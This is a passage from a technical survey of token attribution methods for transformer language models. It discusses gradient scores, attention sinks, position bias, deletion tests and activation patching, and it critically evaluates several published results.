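| Integrated gradients | 0.220 | 0.448 | 0.336 |
| Embedding length | 0.299 | 0.420 | 0.272 |
| LogAt | 0.341 | 0.518 | 0.378 |
| NormXLogit | 0.341 | 0.519 | 0.363 |

Length did better than both gradient methods on sentiment, where rare words such as "dreadful" often determine the answer. It was no better than a random ranking on the other two tasks. Multiplying LogAt by length made almost no difference in Llama 2 and made the score slightly worse on QNLI. Length was more useful in BERT and DeBERTa, where it beat a random ranking on all three tasks and usually improved LogAt.

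Length alone had its best result on a fourth task, rating how similar two sentences are. In DeBERTa, it did better than every other method tested, including NormXLogit. Abbasi and colleagues suggest a reason that has more to do with the dataset than the model: the paired sentences often start alike, and the words that distinguish them tend to be rare ones near the end.

A score that is fixed for each word must fail when the word's importance depends on its role in the sentence. For example, the verb agrees with "sister" in "The sister of the doctors writes" but with "doctors" in "The doctors of the sister write". If the embedding of "doctors" is longer than that of "sister", scoring by length ranks "doctors" higher in both sentences, which is wrong for the first.

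### Attention sinks and the two ends of a text

Some of the attribution at the start of a text goes to attention sinks, tokens that get a lot of attention regardless of their content. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights have to sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still attend somewhere. The first token is a convenient default because every later position can attend to it.

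The first token's hidden state is also unusual. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) finds exceptionally long vectors, especially at the first token, in every version of Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen2 that it shows. Within one model, these vectors all point in nearly the same direction, so most of each vector must be the same whichever word produced it.

The sliding window makes every word the first token of an input once. If "bank" gets a high score in that position, it may be because any first token would. Replacing "bank" with another word would separate the effect of the position from the effect of the word. Deleting "bank" would mix the two, because the next word would become the first token.

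Early positions can also gain influence without any learned sink. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, model how influence spreads when attention depends only on position. In block $l$, let $A_l$ be the matrix of attention weights averaged over heads and texts, and let $\lambda_l$ be the size of the attention output as a share of the combined size of that output and the residual stream. The block then mixes positions according to

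$$R_l=(1-\lambda_l)I+\lambda_lA_l ,$$

where the identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection. The product $R_L\cdots R_1$ covers all $L$ blocks, and its last row gives the influence of each input position on the next-token prediction.

A three-token text illustrates the theory. Suppose each position attends equally to itself and everything before it. Without residual connections, the three tokens have equal shares after one block, but shares of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 after two. The first token can attend only to itself, so it keeps all its influence while later tokens pass some of theirs back. Its share approaches 1 as more blocks are added. Earlier theory predicted this collapse, which real models don't show. Adding residual connections with $\lambda=0.5$ changes the two-block shares to 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. Both ends now have more influence than the middle, even though the calculation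 uses no information about the words.

After one block with residual connections, the shares in this example are 0.17, 0.17 and 0.67, so the first token has no advantage over the second. The advantage arises when later blocks repeat the mixing, so a whole-network gradient taken at the embeddings can favour the first token even when a score limited to the first block would not.

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their predictions with gradient norms at the embeddings, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The rank correlation across positions was 0.91 for the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM model and 0.88 for MPT-7B. Without residual connections, the correlations were −0.57 and −0.43. When the researchers added a simple average effect of content, in which a token attends to itself a little more or less than to others, the correlations fell to 0.83 and 0.53, although the predicted distribution for BLOOM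 came closer to the measured one on another metric.

The match supports the view that position strongly affects average gradient norms. But like Rahimi and colleagues' correlations, an average over 1,000 prompts can't show how much a particular word's score depends on its sentence. The theory also leaves out feed-forward networks. Its detailed predictions are for models with ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, so they don't carry over directly to Llama's rotary encoding.

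### Collocation

A word can also matter because it often occurs with the predicted word. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, studied this in OPT-125M, a small decoder. They split the final logits into one part for each input token, plus a remainder from the model's bias terms. They subtracted one token's part and measured how far the log probability of the next word fell.

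The split is exact for the computation that took place, but subtracting a token's part differs from deleting the token, because the attention weights and the slopes of the feed-forward network stay as they were with the token present. If deleting "river" would make the model attend more to "muddy", this measure doesn't include that change. For words with several pieces, Oh and Schuler subtracted all the pieces together instead of adding up separate scores, which avoids counting a shared effect more than once.

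A regression modeled the size of the largest effect that any context word had on each of 162,882 predicted words. It started with distance and a few other baseline factors, then added one explanation at a time, always the one that improved the fit most.

| Explanation | Improvement in log-likelihood | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| The words often occur next to each other | 6,151 | 1.22 |
| The words often occur in the same document | 3,195 | 1.29 |
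| The words have a direct grammatical relation | 1,982 | 1.06 |
| The words refer to the same thing | 26 | 0.12 |

Oh and Schuler conclude that the model relies mainly on collocation, as when "wedding" predicts "groom". The order in which factors were added to the regression probably exaggerates how much more collocation matters than grammar. Grammatically related words often occur together, and the regression credits whatever both factors could explain to the one added first. In the final regression, the coefficient for grammar is not far below the two for collocation.

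A second test measured how often the most influential words in a sentence were grammatically related to the predicted word. The figure was 83% for adjectives and their nouns, which are strong collocates, compared with 36% for random choices. It was 70% for verbs and their direct objects, compared with 22% for random choices, even though these pairs are much weaker collocates, so collocation doesn't explain everything. Reference to the same person or thing had little effect unless the word itself was repeated. When the model predicted a personal pronoun, the most influential word belonged to an earlier mention of the same thing only 27% of the time, compared with 37% for choosing the latest pronoun.

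Oh and Schuler also found that their measure correlated weakly with gradient norms at the embeddings and even more weakly with attention weights, though the correlation with attention was highest in the first block. They point out that the gradient of a log probability approaches zero when the model is nearly certain, so gradient norms then understate the importance of every context word.

Collocation is a property of a pair of words, which makes it different from both the identity of one token and that token's full meaning in context. "Wedding" can matter a great deal for predicting "groom" and hardly at all for predicting "hospital", so the same word's score may change when the model is predicting something else. The evidence comes from one small model and English text, so this is an early result that may not hold for larger models.

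### Scoring the same token in several sentences

The most direct way to separate the effect of a token's identity from that of its context is to score the same tokens in different sentences and see how much the scores vary. Suppose "bank" scores 0.6 in one sentence and 0.4 in another, while "the" scores 0.1 in both. The four scores average 0.3, and their squared deviations from that average are 0.09, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04, which sum to 0.18.

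Now replace each score with its token's average, 0.5 for "bank" and 0.1 for "the". All four values are 0.2 away from 0.3, so their squared deviations add up to 0.16. The remaining 0.02 comes from the difference between the two scores for "bank". In general,

$$\sum_{t,c}(s_{tc}-\bar s)^2=\sum_{t,c}(\bar s_t-\bar s)^2+\sum_{t,c}(s_{tc}-\bar s_t)^2 ,$$

where $s_{tc}$ is the score of token $t$ in sentence $c$, $\bar s_t$ is the token's average and $\bar s$ is the overall average. Identity explains $0.16/0.18$, or 89%, of the variation.

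That percentage depends as much on the chosen words as on the method. If the second token were "shore", with scores of 0.4 and 0.6, both tokens would average 0.5 and identity would explain none of the variation in scores, even though the scores for "bank" had not changed. A set that mixes nouns with "the" and "of" will nearly always make identity look dominant. A fairer test of whether scores follow meaning would compare nouns of similar frequency.

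Small samples inflate the percentage too. With 100 tokens that each appear in two sentences, token identity would seem to explain about 50% of the variation even if the scores were random, because each token's average absorbs half of the noise. With 20 sentences per token, the figure drops to about 5%. Shuffling the token labels and repeating the calculation gives the right baseline for any dataset.

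The sentences also have to keep "bank" in the same position and use the same target word, as "The river bank was" and "The savings bank was" can. If "bank" were the third word in one sentence and the ninth in the other, an effect of position would look like an effect of context. A claim about meaning also needs the control with "merchant bank", because changing the neighbouring word can affect the score even when the meaning of "bank" stays the same.

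Rahimi and colleagues' sliding windows are well suited to part of this analysis because they contain many occurrences of common words such as "the", each scored at every position. At a fixed layer and position, a researcher could calculate how much of the variation in scores is between different words and how much is between occurrences of the same word. The variation between occurrences of the same word would include the effect of the predicted token, which differs from window to window.

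*Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) similarly measures the average of a token's hidden states across contexts and how far they spread around that average. A large spread doesn't guarantee that the token's attribution scores vary, because the hidden states may differ in ways that don't affect the output.

### Randomising the weights

Scoring the same token in several sentences can reveal that its score depends on the token's identity or position, but it can't show whether training produced that pattern. Recalculating the scores after randomising the model's weights can test this, ideally with several sets of random weights, because a single set can give some tokens higher scores by chance.

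If the blocks are random but the embeddings are trained, "bank" could still score higher than "the" because of the embeddings. For example, the gradient norm tends to be higher for short embeddings due to the rescaling step. Randomising the embedding table as well removes this source, since all the vectors then have similar lengths and no relation to word frequency. Single-token nouns should then score about the same as single-token function words at the same position, when averaged over many random models.

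Even then, longer words would still get higher totals when researchers add up the scores of their pieces, because the tokenizer has not changed. Researchers could therefore use the random model to estimate how much of the preference for content words comes from counting pieces. Position effects could also remain, because a random decoder still has residual connections and still prevents tokens from attending to later ones. If its profile matched the trained model's, that would be much stronger evidence that the architecture produces the profile than scrambled text can provide. Herasimchyk and colleagues' calculation doesn't settle this, because they measured attention strength in trained models.

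A score can change completely when a model's weights are randomized and still ignore context. For example, replacing the embedding table with a random one gives "bank" an unrelated embedding length, so this score depends on training. But in the trained Llama 2, the embedding length of "bank" is the same in every sentence that contains the word.

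## Does removing high-scoring tokens change the prediction?

Randomising the weights can show that a score depends on what the model learned, but not that the score is correct for a particular token. The most direct check is to remove "river" from "The river bank was" and measure how the probability of "muddy" changes. Researchers usually do this on a larger scale, removing the tokens that a method ranks highest and comparing the effect with that of removing random tokens.

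### Deletion and retention tests

A deletion test has four steps:

1. Run the model on the full text and record the log probability of the target word.
2. Rank the tokens by their attribution scores.
3. Remove the top $k$ percent and run the model again.
4. Record the change in log probability, $\Delta_k$, then repeat for other values of $k$ and for many texts.

A deletion test removes the highest-scoring tokens to check whether they are necessary, as a group, for the prediction. If the scores are good, the prediction's probability should fall sharply after only a few removals. A retention test instead keeps the top $k$ percent of tokens and removes the rest, to check whether the top tokens are sufficient. The probability should then stay high if the scores are good.

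The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, condenses a deletion test into one number. The curve plots log probability against the share of tokens removed, and the area lies between this curve and the original level. Liu and colleagues calculate it with trapezoids:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\sum_i\tfrac12\,(k_{i+1}-k_i)\,(\Delta_{k_i}+\Delta_{k_{i+1}}).$$

Suppose removing 5%, 10% and 20% of the tokens changes the log probability by −1, −2 and −3. The first trapezoid is $\tfrac12\times0.05\times(-3)=-0.075$ and the second is $\tfrac12\times0.10\times(-5)=-0.25$, which total −0.325. Dividing by the width of 0.15 gives the average change over that range, about −2.2. With this sign convention, a more negative number means better scores.

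### Ways to remove a token

Deleting "river" from "The river bank was" also moves "bank" from third place to second, so the effect of the missing word is mixed with the effect of the shift. Deletion can also leave an ungrammatical sentence, which may make the model's prediction worse for reasons unrelated to the deleted word's meaning.

Masking keeps the other words in place. In BERT, researchers can replace the removed word with a mask token. Most decoders have no such token, but researchers can instead block attention to the position of "river" so that later positions receive no information from it.

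Zeroing a token's embedding is easier but doesn't remove its position. In a Llama model, a zero vector stays zero after rescaling, and the attention layers have no bias terms, so the zeroed position has a query, key and value of zero in the first block. Because its value is zero, other positions copy nothing from it. But its zero key gives an attention score of zero, which the softmax turns into a positive weight, so the zeroed position can still take attention away from real words. Its zero query makes it attend equally to itself and everything before it, so after the first block it contains an average of material from the earlier words, which later blocks can use.

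Replacing "river" with another word, as in "The savings bank was", gives the model an ordinary sentence. However, the result depends on the substitute, because it compares two words. Replacing "river" with "lake" might hardly change the probability of "muddy", even though "river" is the reason the model predicts it. Averaging over several substitutes reduces this dependence but requires more runs.

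### Zeroing the top 5, 10 and 20 percent

Liu and colleagues tested their Jacobian Scopes by zeroing embeddings in six models, using 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. On LAMBADA, the target was the last word of a passage of at least 50 words. On IWSLT2017, the prompt contained a German sentence and its English translation, and the target was the last word of the translation. The table gives the AOPC on LAMBADA.

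| Score | LLaMA-3.2 1B | LLaMA-3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma-3 1B | Gemma-3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.26 | −0.23 | −0.35 | −0.29 | −0.42 | −0.29 |
| Integrated gradients | −1.10 | −0.67 | −1.71 | −1.39 | −0.64 | −1.43 |
| Input times gradient | −1.28 | −1.12 | −1.72 | −1.39 | −1.56 | −1.70 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.30 | −1.16 | −1.68 | −1.34 | −1.64 | −1.78 |
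| Temperature Scope | −1.32 | −1.17 | −1.86 | −1.55 | −1.66 | −1.78 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.32 | −1.17 | −1.77 | −1.41 | −1.67 | −1.81 |

All the gradient methods do much better than random choice, so they find tokens whose removal has an unusually large effect on the model. The differences between them are mostly small. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, Fisher Scope beats input times gradient by 0.04, while both beat random choice by more than 1. The standard errors are only 0.01 or 0.02, so some of the small differences may be real, but they would rarely be a strong reason to choose one method over another. Integrated gradients, however, does clearly worse than the others in both LLaMA models and the smaller Gemma model.

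The ranking of methods is less consistent on the translation task. In Gemma-3 4B, Fisher Scope and integrated gradients tie at −1.20, followed by input times gradient at −1.17 and Temperature Scope at −0.99.

The size of these effects in terms of probability is unclear, because Liu and colleagues describe the results as averages over the three percentages but give a formula for an area. If −1.32 is an average, the target's probability falls to about 27% of its original value. If it is an area over a width of 0.15, the average change in log probability is −8.8, and the target's probability falls almost to zero. The comparison between methods is the same either way.

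A more serious uncertainty is whether Liu and colleagues excluded the first token, which they don't say. Zeroing it could do damage unrelated to meaning. Llama's tokenizer normally puts a special start token there, which serves as an attention sink. The first position can attend only to itself, and Llama's feed-forward networks lack bias terms, so a zeroed first token stays exactly zero in every block. Heads that normally direct spare attention to it would lose their usual target, which might disrupt almost any prediction.

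A passage of 80 tokens has four in its top 5%. A method that always ranks the start token among those four would zero it in every passage, while random choice would zero it in only 5% of passages. Zeroing the start token could therefore account for part of the gap between gradient methods and random choice. It probably doesn't explain the order of the methods, since integrated gradients favoured early tokens in LLaMA-3.2 but did worse than the others. Researchers could settle the question by repeating the test with the first token excluded from every ranking, including the random one.

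The test measures the probability of the target word. Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope do not use that word, but they usually match or beat methods that do. Liu and colleagues infer that the tokens with the most influence on the whole distribution also drive particular predictions within it. But both Scopes may just be good at finding tokens whose removal disrupts the model in general. Measuring the target's logit relative to that of another plausible word would help distinguish these explanations, because general disruption should lower both logits.

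### A test that leaves the start token alone

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, also zeroed embeddings, but only for certain tokens. On Known 1000, a set of factual statements to complete, they excluded special tokens. They zeroed only tokens in the supporting paragraph on SQuAD v2.0, a question-answering dataset, and only tokens in the film review on IMDb.

Their own method, LTP, begins with the target word's row of the unembedding matrix and carries it backwards through every block to the embeddings. This produces a vector $t_i^0$ for each position, and the token's score is $x_i^0\cdot t_i^0$. The method resembles gradient times input, with changes that address two of its problems:

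- LTP treats the divisor in each rescaling step as a constant, so a token keeps the credit for what first-block attention copies from it, most of which gradient times input leaves out.
- LTP splits credit for products. Suppose a feed-forward unit multiplies two quantities $u$ and $v$. Gradient times input assigns $uv$ to each, which adds up to $2uv$. LTP gives each a weight of one half, so the total is $uv$.

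In attention, LTP gives half the weight to the values that a head copies and a quarter each to the queries and keys that determine where it attends.

The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each cell gives the area under the probability curve for the deletion test (lower is better), then for the retention test (higher is better). The figures appear to be percentages of the original probability.

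| Score | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 14.2 / 22.8 | 50.6 / 52.4 | 84.4 / 85.9 |
| Gradient | 12.1 / 22.9 | 50.0 / 46.7 | 84.5 / 84.6 |
| Input times gradient | 12.6 / 21.3 | 34.1 / 63.2 | 82.7 / 84.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.9 / 24.5 | 17.9 / 79.5 | 81.3 / 92.4 |
| Mean attention from the last token | 6.6 / 25.8 | 17.1 / 89.5 | 79.9 / 91.4 |
| LTP | 5.8 / 33.9 | 17.7 / 92.5 | 69.3 / 99.5 |

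LTP has the best retention result on all three datasets, but average attention does slightly better in the deletion test on SQuAD. The IMDb results are hard to interpret for most methods because zeroing random parts of a review lowers the probability very little, which leaves limited room for a good ranking to improve on a bad one.

The plain gradient performs close to random choice here, in sharp contrast to Liu and colleagues' results. Integrated gradients, their weakest gradient method in LLaMA, is the strongest of the three gradient methods in this test. Protecting the start token may partly explain the difference. But the two tests also use different models and tasks, and papers sometimes turn a gradient vector into a single number in different ways. Comparing both sets of scores on the same texts, with and without the start token, would show how much that token matters.

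### Replacing words instead of blanking them

In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) compared scores with the effects of ordinary substitutions. Most of their prompts were synthetic lists of records, each with a word and a letter, followed by a question about one of the words. They scored 12 tokens per prompt, including those in the relevant record, some from other records and some filler. They replaced each token with another of the same kind, for example swapping one unused letter for another, and measured how much the correct answer's logit changed relative to the logit of a letter that was never an answer. For natural text, they used SQuAD questions with one-word answers and measured the change in the answer's log probability.

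They did this twice for every token, with two different random substitutes, and used the average size of the change as the token's true influence. These estimates are noisy, since the rank correlation between the effects of the two replacements was only 0.59 to 0.71 across nine datasets. A score that has a similar correlation with the effect of one replacement therefore predicts that effect about as well as a second replacement of the same token does.

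RIFT treats attention as a network of electrical connections. In layer $l$, the connection from position $j$ to position $i$ has conductance

$$c_l(i,j)=\tfrac12\left(\bar A_{ij}^{\,l}+\delta_{ij}\right),$$

where $\bar A_{ij}^{\,l}$ is the attention weight averaged over heads, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the positions are the same and 0 otherwise. The second term represents the residual connection. Resistance is the inverse of conductance. RIFT finds the route from a token to the answer position with the lowest total resistance, and the token's score is the inverse of that total.

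For example, in a model with three blocks, if we ignore each token's attention to itself, staying at the same position has a resistance of 2 per block. Moving to the answer position through an attention weight of 0.5 has a resistance of 4, so staying, moving and then staying again gives a total of 8. If the attention weight is 0.02, the move alone has a resistance of 100 and the total is 104, so one small attention weight is enough to give a token a low score.

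Jin and colleagues first expected a different measure, which adds up all the routes, to work best, but found during exploration that the single best route was a much better predictor. Before calculating labels for 576 new prompts, they fixed the code, the sample sizes and a rule for success. The rule required RIFT to beat token distance and two older attention-based methods in every dataset, with a 95% confidence interval above zero. RIFT met this rule in all 27 comparisons, across four Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. Its correlation with a single replacement was 0.48 to 0.63, or 77% to 96% of the agreement between two replacements. Its correlation with the average of both replacements was 0.52 to 0.68.

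On the synthetic prompts, gradient times input reached only 0.18 to 0.33, even though it uses a gradient of the answer itself. This is fairly direct evidence against relying on that score at the embeddings. It is weaker evidence about the gradient norm, which Jin and colleagues used as an alternative label but did not test as a predictor of replacements.

RIFT uses attention from every layer, so it isn't a first-layer score. Its best route from the token containing the answer usually had a single move. On the synthetic prompts, this move in the Qwen3 models was most often at layer 20 of 28 or layer 25 of 36, depending on the model, so the most useful attention was far from the first block.

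Much of RIFT's success comes from finding the relevant record. In the synthetic data, a simple label that marks tokens in relevant records correlates with the replacement effects at 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's correlation. Among tokens outside those records, RIFT's correlation falls to between 0.19 and 0.33, although the two replacements also agree less with each other there, at 0.29 to 0.43. The prompts are at most 307 tokens long and the largest model has 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the result extends to long documents or larger models.

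### Building ablations into the score

AT2, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used to prune documents in 2025, learns from ablations instead of using them only as a test. For each head $h$ in every layer, it takes the average attention $\bar a_j^{\,h}$ from the generated tokens to source token $j$. The token's score is

$$s_j=\sum_h\theta_h\,\bar a_j^{\,h}.$$

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn the coefficients $\theta_h$ by removing random sets of source tokens from many training examples and measuring how much less likely the original answer becomes. They fit the coefficients so that the summed scores of the removed tokens predict these changes as well as possible. A head that attends strongly to punctuation regardless of the answer should get a coefficient near zero, while a head that retrieves the answer should get a large one.

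After training, AT2 can score a new prompt without further ablations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that it performs about as well as methods that run many ablations for each prompt. A researcher could use the same procedure to test early attention fairly, by learning coefficients for the first-block heads alone and measuring how much of AT2's accuracy remains.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, include an ablation in the score itself:

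$$\mathrm{Attr}_i=M_i\,(\beta S_i+\gamma I_i).$$

$M_i$ is the token's share of the attention-based influence that reaches the target position. $S_i$ measures the curvature of the target's log probability, using second derivatives. $I_i$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both default to 0.5.

Pramanik and colleagues evaluated HETA with softer versions of the deletion and retention tests, which randomly blank parts of each token's vector according to the token's attribution score. On LongRA, a dataset with distracting sentences between related words, HETA scored 10.3 on the softer deletion test with GPT-J 6B, compared with 1.87 for integrated gradients and 2.05 for the best of the other methods. The gap was similarly large in Llama-3.1 70B.

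HETA has an advantage in a token-removal test because one of its parts, $I_i$, already measures the effect of removing a token. Oddly, in a comparison of HETA's three parts, $I_i$ alone scored the lowest, at 2.23, while the full method scored 9.78.

Another reported result can't be correct as defined. To measure whether scores favour relevant text, Pramanik and colleagues scale the scores to add up to 1, then subtract the total for an irrelevant passage from the total for the relevant one. HETA's scores are never negative, so the difference can't exceed 1, but the reported values range from 4.25 to 5.10. The researchers may have rescaled the results without saying so. Until someone reproduces the numbers, HETA's very large lead over other methods is weak evidence.

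### Two words with the same information

Attribution scores and single deletions can agree and still be misleading. In "The muddy river bank was", either "muddy" or "river" is enough to settle the sense of "bank". If $a$ and $b$ are 1 when these words are present and 0 when they are absent, a simple model of the output is

$$f=\min(1,a+b).$$

With both words present, $a+b$ is 2 and the output is 1. A small change to either input leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero. Deleting either word alone also leaves the output at 1, which agrees with the gradients. But deleting both words reduces the output to 0.

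Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero does better here. It gives each word a score of 0.5, because the output rises over the first half of the path from the baseline to the input and is flat afterwards.

The number of tokens removed can also determine which method wins. Suppose the text includes "old", which has a small effect of its own:

$$f=\min(1,a+b)+0.1c.$$

The gradient ranks "old" first, since its score is 0.1 and the other two words score zero. Integrated gradients ranks "muddy" and "river" first.

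| Ranking | Fall after removing one word | Fall after removing two |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 1 |

The gradient does better when the test removes one word, but integrated gradients does much better when it removes two. A retention test shows the difference with a single word, since keeping only "river" preserves 1 of the original 1.1 and keeping only "old" preserves 0.1.

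Pramanik and colleagues use a similar function, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)$, which is flat near zero, to show that gradients can miss an input's influence. Their curvature term doesn't solve this problem, because the second derivatives are also zero where the function is flat. In the example with "muddy" and "river", HETA would score both words zero, since removing either one alone also has no effect.

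Removing random sets of words, as AT2's training does, can detect the effect of redundant words. Suppose the output is 1 if either "river" or "muddy" is present and 0 if both are missing. If each word is missing half the time, the output averages 1 when "river" is present and 0.5 when it is absent, because "muddy" is still present in half of those cases. The measured effect of "river" is therefore 0.5, as is that of "muddy". RIFT's labels come from replacing one token at a time, so they can miss this kind of redundancy.

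### Inputs unlike the training data

A common objection to these tests is that the altered texts are unlike anything in the model's training data. If the probability of "muddy" falls when several embeddings are set to zero, the missing words may have been important, or the model may be unable to process what is left. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge this problem and use zeroing mainly to make their results comparable with earlier work.

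Removing random tokens is a useful control because it also gives the model unfamiliar zeros. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, random removal produces about a fifth of Fisher Scope's AOPC on LAMBADA, so the unfamiliarity of zeros among typical tokens can't explain the whole effect. But random removal is a poor control for tokens that are unusually disruptive to zero, such as an attention sink. Unfamiliar zeros are a bigger problem for retention tests than for deletion tests, because keeping only the top 5% of tokens means zeroing the other 95%.

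In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) propose training classifiers on many texts with missing words. A fall in confidence when words are removed is then easier to attribute to the loss of those words, rather than to the input being unlike the training data.

This works best for a model that a researcher is about to train anyway. An existing language model needs further training, and the test then measures the new model instead of the original. Frequent practice at predicting with words missing could teach the new model to use "muddy" whenever "river" is absent. It would then be less sensitive to losing "river" than the original, even if both make the same predictions on complete texts.

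Researchers who want to explain the original model can use substitutions or compare several ways of removing a token. If "river" has a large effect whether they zero it, block attention to it or replace it with "savings", the effect is probably not an artefact of one method.

### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some attribution scores can be no better than guessing at how a model behaves near an input. The theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, or from an average over several baselines. With a linear method, if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients meets both conditions when each token's score is a signed sum.

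The idea behind the proof can be shown with a single input whose baseline is 0 and actual value is 1. Suppose one model's output rises steadily from 0 to 0.5 between those values, while another's rises from 0 to 1 at the halfway point and then falls to 0.5. Integrated gradients gives the input a score of 0.5 in both models because the total change in output is the same. But increasing the input slightly would raise the first model's output and lower the second's, so the score can't be used to predict the effect.

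Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to any rule that infers the model's local behaviour from such scores. In the worst case, the rule's rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss. The result requires the set of possible models to include pairs like the one above, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

These are worst-case results, so they don't conflict with integrated gradients beating random choice in deletion tests on real models. They also concern small changes around the actual input. In the one-input example, the score of 0.5 exactly equals the effect of resetting the input to its baseline, so it correctly measures the effect of removal even though it is uninformative about small changes.

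The theorems also do not cover first-layer scores that are not complete. These include gradient norms, gradient times input, attention weights, and the version of integrated gradients that Liu and colleagues tested, which is not complete because it uses vector lengths. A signed gradient would distinguish the two models correctly because it measures the slope at the input, but it would still miss the joint effect of "muddy" and "river".

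Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out before choosing a method. For a well-defined question, running the model several times can work better than a more elaborate score. For example, one extra forward pass shows whether the model would still favour "muddy" if "savings" replaced "river".

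## Do interventions inside the model agree with first-layer scores?

Replacing "river" with "savings" shows how much the word affects a prediction, but not where in the network it has its effect. Activation patching can show where. A researcher runs the model on two prompts and replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding hidden state from the other. The model computes everything after that point as usual, so any change in the output comes from the replacement.

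### Patching with two prompts

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* demonstrates the method on GPT-2 small. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The altered prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". Nanda measures the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" because anything that raises both logits equally cancels out.

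Researchers often rescale the result so that 0 means no effect and 1 means that the patch fully restores the clean output:

$$r=\frac{F_{\text{patched}}-F_{\text{altered}}}{F_{\text{clean}}-F_{\text{altered}}}.$$

Nanda patched one hidden state at a time, at every position and depth. In the early blocks, only the position of the second "John" mattered. Around the eighth and ninth of the model's twelve blocks, the effect moved to the last position, without passing through the words in between.

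We know the values of $r$ at both ends of this pattern in advance. The prompts differ in one token, so patching that token's embedding turns the altered prompt into the clean one, and $r$ is always 1. After the last block, the model reads its prediction from the last position, so $r$ is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Patching an embedding is the same as replacing a word in the text, so patching gives new information only after at least one block.

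The direction of the patch also matters. Copying clean states into the altered run tests whether a hidden state is sufficient to restore the answer. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, instead copy altered states into the clean run, which tests whether the original state is necessary. Suppose two positions both contain information about "river", and later blocks need only one of them. Copying the clean state into either position restores the prediction, but copying the altered state into only one leaves it unchanged.

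### Separating a token's identity from its context

Patching the embedding at a position changes only which token is there, while patching the hidden state after a later block also transfers the contextual information added there by that point. Let $E_l$ be the change in the output from patching one position after block $l$, and $E_0$ the change from patching its embedding. The difference $E_l-E_0$ is the extra effect of that contextual information.

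For example, suppose the clean prompt is "The river bank was" and the altered prompt is "The savings shop was". The output is the logit of "muddy" minus the logit of "closed", which is 4 for the clean prompt and −2 for the altered one. Patching the third position might give these results:

| Patched vector | Output | $E_l$ | $E_l-E_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| After block 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
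| After block 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| After block 10 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The patch in the first row is equivalent to running the model on "The savings bank was", so it measures the effect of "bank" alone. After block 1, the patch also carries a little information from "river", and by block 4 it carries much more. The effect is small again after block 10 because the relevant information has already reached the position of "was". A fall in $E_l$ therefore doesn't mean that the hidden state at "bank" has lost its context.

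The test is simpler if "bank" is the third word in both prompts, as in "The river bank was" and "The savings bank was". Then $E_0$ is exactly zero, and any effect of patching "bank" after a later block comes from the context. The control with "merchant bank" is still needed to distinguish a change of meaning from a change in the neighbouring word.

The test measures only information that reaches the prediction through the position of "bank", but "was" can also attend to "river" directly. The first block may therefore still use "river" even if the effect after block 1 is small. Busigin and Pinter used similar patches to show that GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 take more than one block to join the pieces of a word.

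### When later positions read a token

In a decoder, the hidden state at an earlier position can affect the next prediction only if a later position attends to it. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Artzy and Schwartz (2024) tested how deep into the network these earlier states continue to matter. In four language models and four tasks, they replaced the hidden states of earlier tokens at a chosen layer with random vectors. They also swapped in hidden states from other prompts, for example replacing the state for "Italy" with the one for "France" in a question about Italy's capital.

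| Replacement | In the upper layers | In earlier layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | often little or no loss in the final 30–50% of layers | performance can fall to chance |
| "France" for "Italy" | the answer stays "Rome" in the top third | the answer becomes "Paris" |

In a model with 32 blocks, the final 30–50% is roughly the last 10 to 16 blocks. By that point, the necessary information from the text has usually reached the last position, and the remaining blocks mainly process it there. This fits Nanda's example, in which the information about the name reached the last position about two-thirds of the way through GPT-2 small.

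The lack of damage in the upper layers is stronger evidence than the damage in the earlier layers. If a model answers correctly with random vectors at the earlier positions, it can't depend on what those positions contained. A failure is harder to interpret, since random vectors may disrupt attention in ways unrelated to the lost information. Swapping the hidden state for "France" with the one for "Italy" largely avoids this problem because both come from real text.

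These results are a good reason to score tokens before the upper layers, where changing a token's hidden state may no longer affect the prediction. But they don't favour the first block over a later one such as the tenth. A gradient taken at the embeddings accounts for every block in which the model may use a token, while a first-block attention weight accounts for only one.

### Estimating patches with gradients

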